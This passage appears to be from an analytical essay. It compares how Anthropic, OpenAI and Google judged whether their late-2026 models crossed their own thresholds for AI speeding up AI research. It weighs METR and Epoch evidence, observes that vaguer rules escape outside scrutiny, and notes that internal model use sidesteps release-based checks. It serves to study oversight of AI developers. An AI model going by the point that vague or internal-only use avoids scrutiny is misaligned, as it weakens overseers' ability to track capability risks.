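An evaluator could read the same evidence carefully and conclude that Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling. The strongest reason is that a system card is about one model, while METR measured a year of progress at a whole company. Mythos 5.2 can't have caused a speed-up that began in October 2025, and nobody could know in the week of its release how much it would speed up the next year. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold is about overall capabilities. Finally, the estimate of 1.9 is below 2, though plausible analyses give results on both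 sides of 2.

This defends a narrow statement about Mythos 5.2, but it works less well for what readers would have taken from that statement, because Anthropic's test has never been only about the model. The test is whether the company observes *or expects* a doubling, and since April Anthropic had answered it in its system cards with evidence about the company's overall pace. If Anthropic expected a doubling on 10 November, it is hard to see what it could have learned since the 9th. With the declaration, Anthropic largely conceded Mowshowitz's point, at least about the company.

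Part of the trouble may be how Anthropic had come to paraphrase its own rule. The September system card describes the threshold as a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The policy sets no minimum duration for the doubling and requires only that automation plausibly account for much of it. On METR's central estimates, the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, so AI by itself has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. That would fall short of a doubling caused entirely by AI, but it would comfortably meet the threshold as the policy words it, because 80% is surely "much" of the increase.

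### OpenAI: High but not Critical

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, rates two models in the family differently for self-improvement: Astra is High and Sol is below High. A High rating means that a model gives each researcher about as much help as an engineer would, and it mainly requires stronger security.

Astra's rating is consistent with OpenAI's August figure of about three AI-agent workdays for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but to support the rating, the agents' combined work would only need to be worth that of one engineer per researcher.

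OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical for self-improvement, and its agents' record supports that verdict. One way for a model to reach Critical is to be a superhuman research agent. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks delegated to them. Even if some of those tasks were impossible, this record falls short of a superhuman research agent's.

The other route is a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. Whether this happened depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch AI's index in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 in November. That is a rate of 24 to 33 points a year, depending on the exact release date. In 2024 the best scores rose by 8 to 15 points a year, so a fivefold speed-up would need at least 40. The comparison is rough, because each score is uncertain by about three points, but it gives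 no reason to think that OpenAI had reached a fivefold speed-up.

OpenAI's pretraining record, published five days after the system card, seems to contradict the verdict but doesn't overturn it, because pretraining loss is a poor measure for this threshold. Loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February, well above five and for several months. But OpenAI's own example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, and most of that came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. If OpenAI had defined a generation by loss, it might have had to halt with the same models.

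### Google: neither level reached

Google's model card for Gemini 4 reports that the model reached neither of the company's levels for AI research.

The verdict on automation is plausible. METR found in September that one of Anthropic's strongest models was still below expert level at the parts of research that need judgement, and every research team does some work of that kind.

Google's verdict on acceleration is much harder to assess, because its threshold has no number and no named baseline years. Even if Google's progress had doubled in the past year, as Anthropic's probably did, outsiders couldn't show that the verdict was wrong. Anthropic's verdict is disputed because its rule is precise enough for METR and others to test, and a company with a vaguer rule avoids such disputes.

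### One company's evidence under another's rule

The companies' verdicts differ at least partly because their rules do. METR's estimates for Anthropic would produce a different result under each:

| Rule | Likely verdict on Anthropic's evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: acceleration | Met, or too close to rule out | Pace about twice the baseline, mostly because of AI |
| Anthropic: substitution | Not met | Senior researchers still needed |
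| OpenAI: High | Met | Staff get more help than one engineer each would give |
| OpenAI: Critical | Not met | Pace far below five times, no superhuman research agent |
| Google: acceleration | Probably met | A doubling is substantial on most readings |
| Google: automation | Probably not met | Models still weak at research judgement |

Under OpenAI's framework, Anthropic would have needed stronger security, probably months before November. Under Google's, it would have needed a safety case before using its best models internally in high-risk ways.

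OpenAI would have found it harder to reach the same verdict under Anthropic's rule. The recent gain on Epoch AI's index is 1.7 to 2.3 times the trend of 14 points a year, but it rests on two uncertain scores, which are weak evidence that a threshold of 2 has been met. Under Anthropic's rule, however, a company's expectations also count. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its chief scientist has written that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If OpenAI expects its plans to succeed, it has a good case for declaring Anthropic's threshold met too.

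### Did any verdict change a release?

None of these verdicts on AI research seems to have stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's assessment and a day before its own declaration. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), announces lower prices than for the previous versions and output up to 30% faster. It also reports that the models helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI's High rating called for better security but did not call for a delay. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity did slow a company down in 2026, when OpenAI partly paused training as GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level, approached it.

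Anthropic treats doubtful results in biology differently from those in AI research. It isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, but it assumes so and applies the safeguards. It concluded that the model falls short of the next level, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but still restricted access to some of the relevant abilities. For AI research, its private estimate in August was just below the threshold, and in the September system card it promises only to keep looking for signs of acceleration and to publish what it finds.

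A filter on biology questions inconveniences some customers, while a comparable restriction on AI research would slow down Anthropic's own staff, and there is less agreement about what that restriction should be. This explains why Anthropic treats the two dangers differently, but it still means the company chooses caution when in doubt about biology and carries on when in doubt about AI research.

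Release is the wrong moment to look for an effect, because a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, its best performer on CoBench, but its researchers were already using it. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that the model is specialised for internal work or that a release would help competitors speed up.
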